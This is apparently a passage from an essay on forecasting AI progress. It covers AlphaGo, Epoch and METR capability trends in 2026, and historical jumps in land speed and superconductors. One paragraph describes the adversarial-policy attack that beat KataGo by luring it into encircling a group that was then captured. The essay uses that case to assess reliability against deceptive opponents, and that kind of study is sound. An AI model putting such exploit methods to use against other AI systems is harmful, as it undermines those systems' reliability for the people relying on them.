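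Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He replied that humans also had exact rules and unlimited practice games, yet needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must assume that the real world contains lessons that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. This is a fair challenge, but the assumption is reasonable for tasks that depend on slow experiments.

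A superhuman rating can also hide serious weaknesses. During the Lee Sedol match, a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute described a "Kasparov Window", in which a machine is superhuman in some respects but has flaws a person can exploit. By the third game, the commentary suggested that Lee was simply outclassed. Lee then won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability, but lost the match 4 to 1.

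KataGo had a worse weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the new program's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without computer help.

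The 12-layer network of 2014 also misjudged whether large groups were alive or dead. KataGo's networks were several times deeper and could use information from the whole board, but they still made this general kind of mistake. Ratings rose by thousands of points in between, mostly from games in which nobody tried this trick. Such failures are better evidence than ratings for forecasting how reliable AI will be in a job where others try to deceive it.

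### General models in 2026

Forecasters can now rely less on games because several organisations track general models directly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A September 2026 Epoch analysis found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

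Epoch noted that the new score was above the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain equals about four months of progress, or less after subtracting the time since the previous record. AI Impacts would not record a jump that small. Anthropic also did not pull far ahead of its competitors the way DeepMind had in Go. On November 17, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Anthropic's. That is closer to what Christiano expected of a field with heavy investment, at least for public models.

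METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached up to 27 hours for public models.

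An increase from 1 hour to 27 hours over 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The current pace is somewhat faster than that average, though METR used new, harder tasks for the latest figure, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. At the current pace, a model released four months after another should have more than twice its time horizon. The newer model may complete projects that the older one almost always failed, and users may call that a sudden gain even though it would be exactly on trend.

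The sharpest change is in training loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict its own code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss should take a larger increase in computation than the last.

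That is a strong break with the earlier trend, but not a jump at one date. If the faster pace lasted ten months and was perfectly even, loss would have fallen as much as in 70 months at the old rate, putting the newest model five years ahead of the old trend. If OpenAI had trained five models in that time, two months apart, each would have been only one year further ahead than the one before. A forecaster who noticed the change after the second model could have fitted a new line and predicted the other three.

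Older technologies have changed pace in this way too. AI Impacts found that the land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards. Measured against a single straight line through all the records, no jump exceeded ten years' worth of progress. In superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, a jump and a change of pace came together. One material discovered in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly rate then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. Forecasts based on the old rate may still be accurate after an isolated jump, but after a change of pace they will get worse every year.

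None of these three trends can show what depth contributes. Successive models differ in their training data, computation and methods as well as in size, and their developers rarely publish the number of layers. The fall in loss could have come from better data or a better training procedure, with no change in depth. AlphaGo Zero improved greatly during training without any added layers, and a chart of its strength over time would not reveal whether layers had been added.
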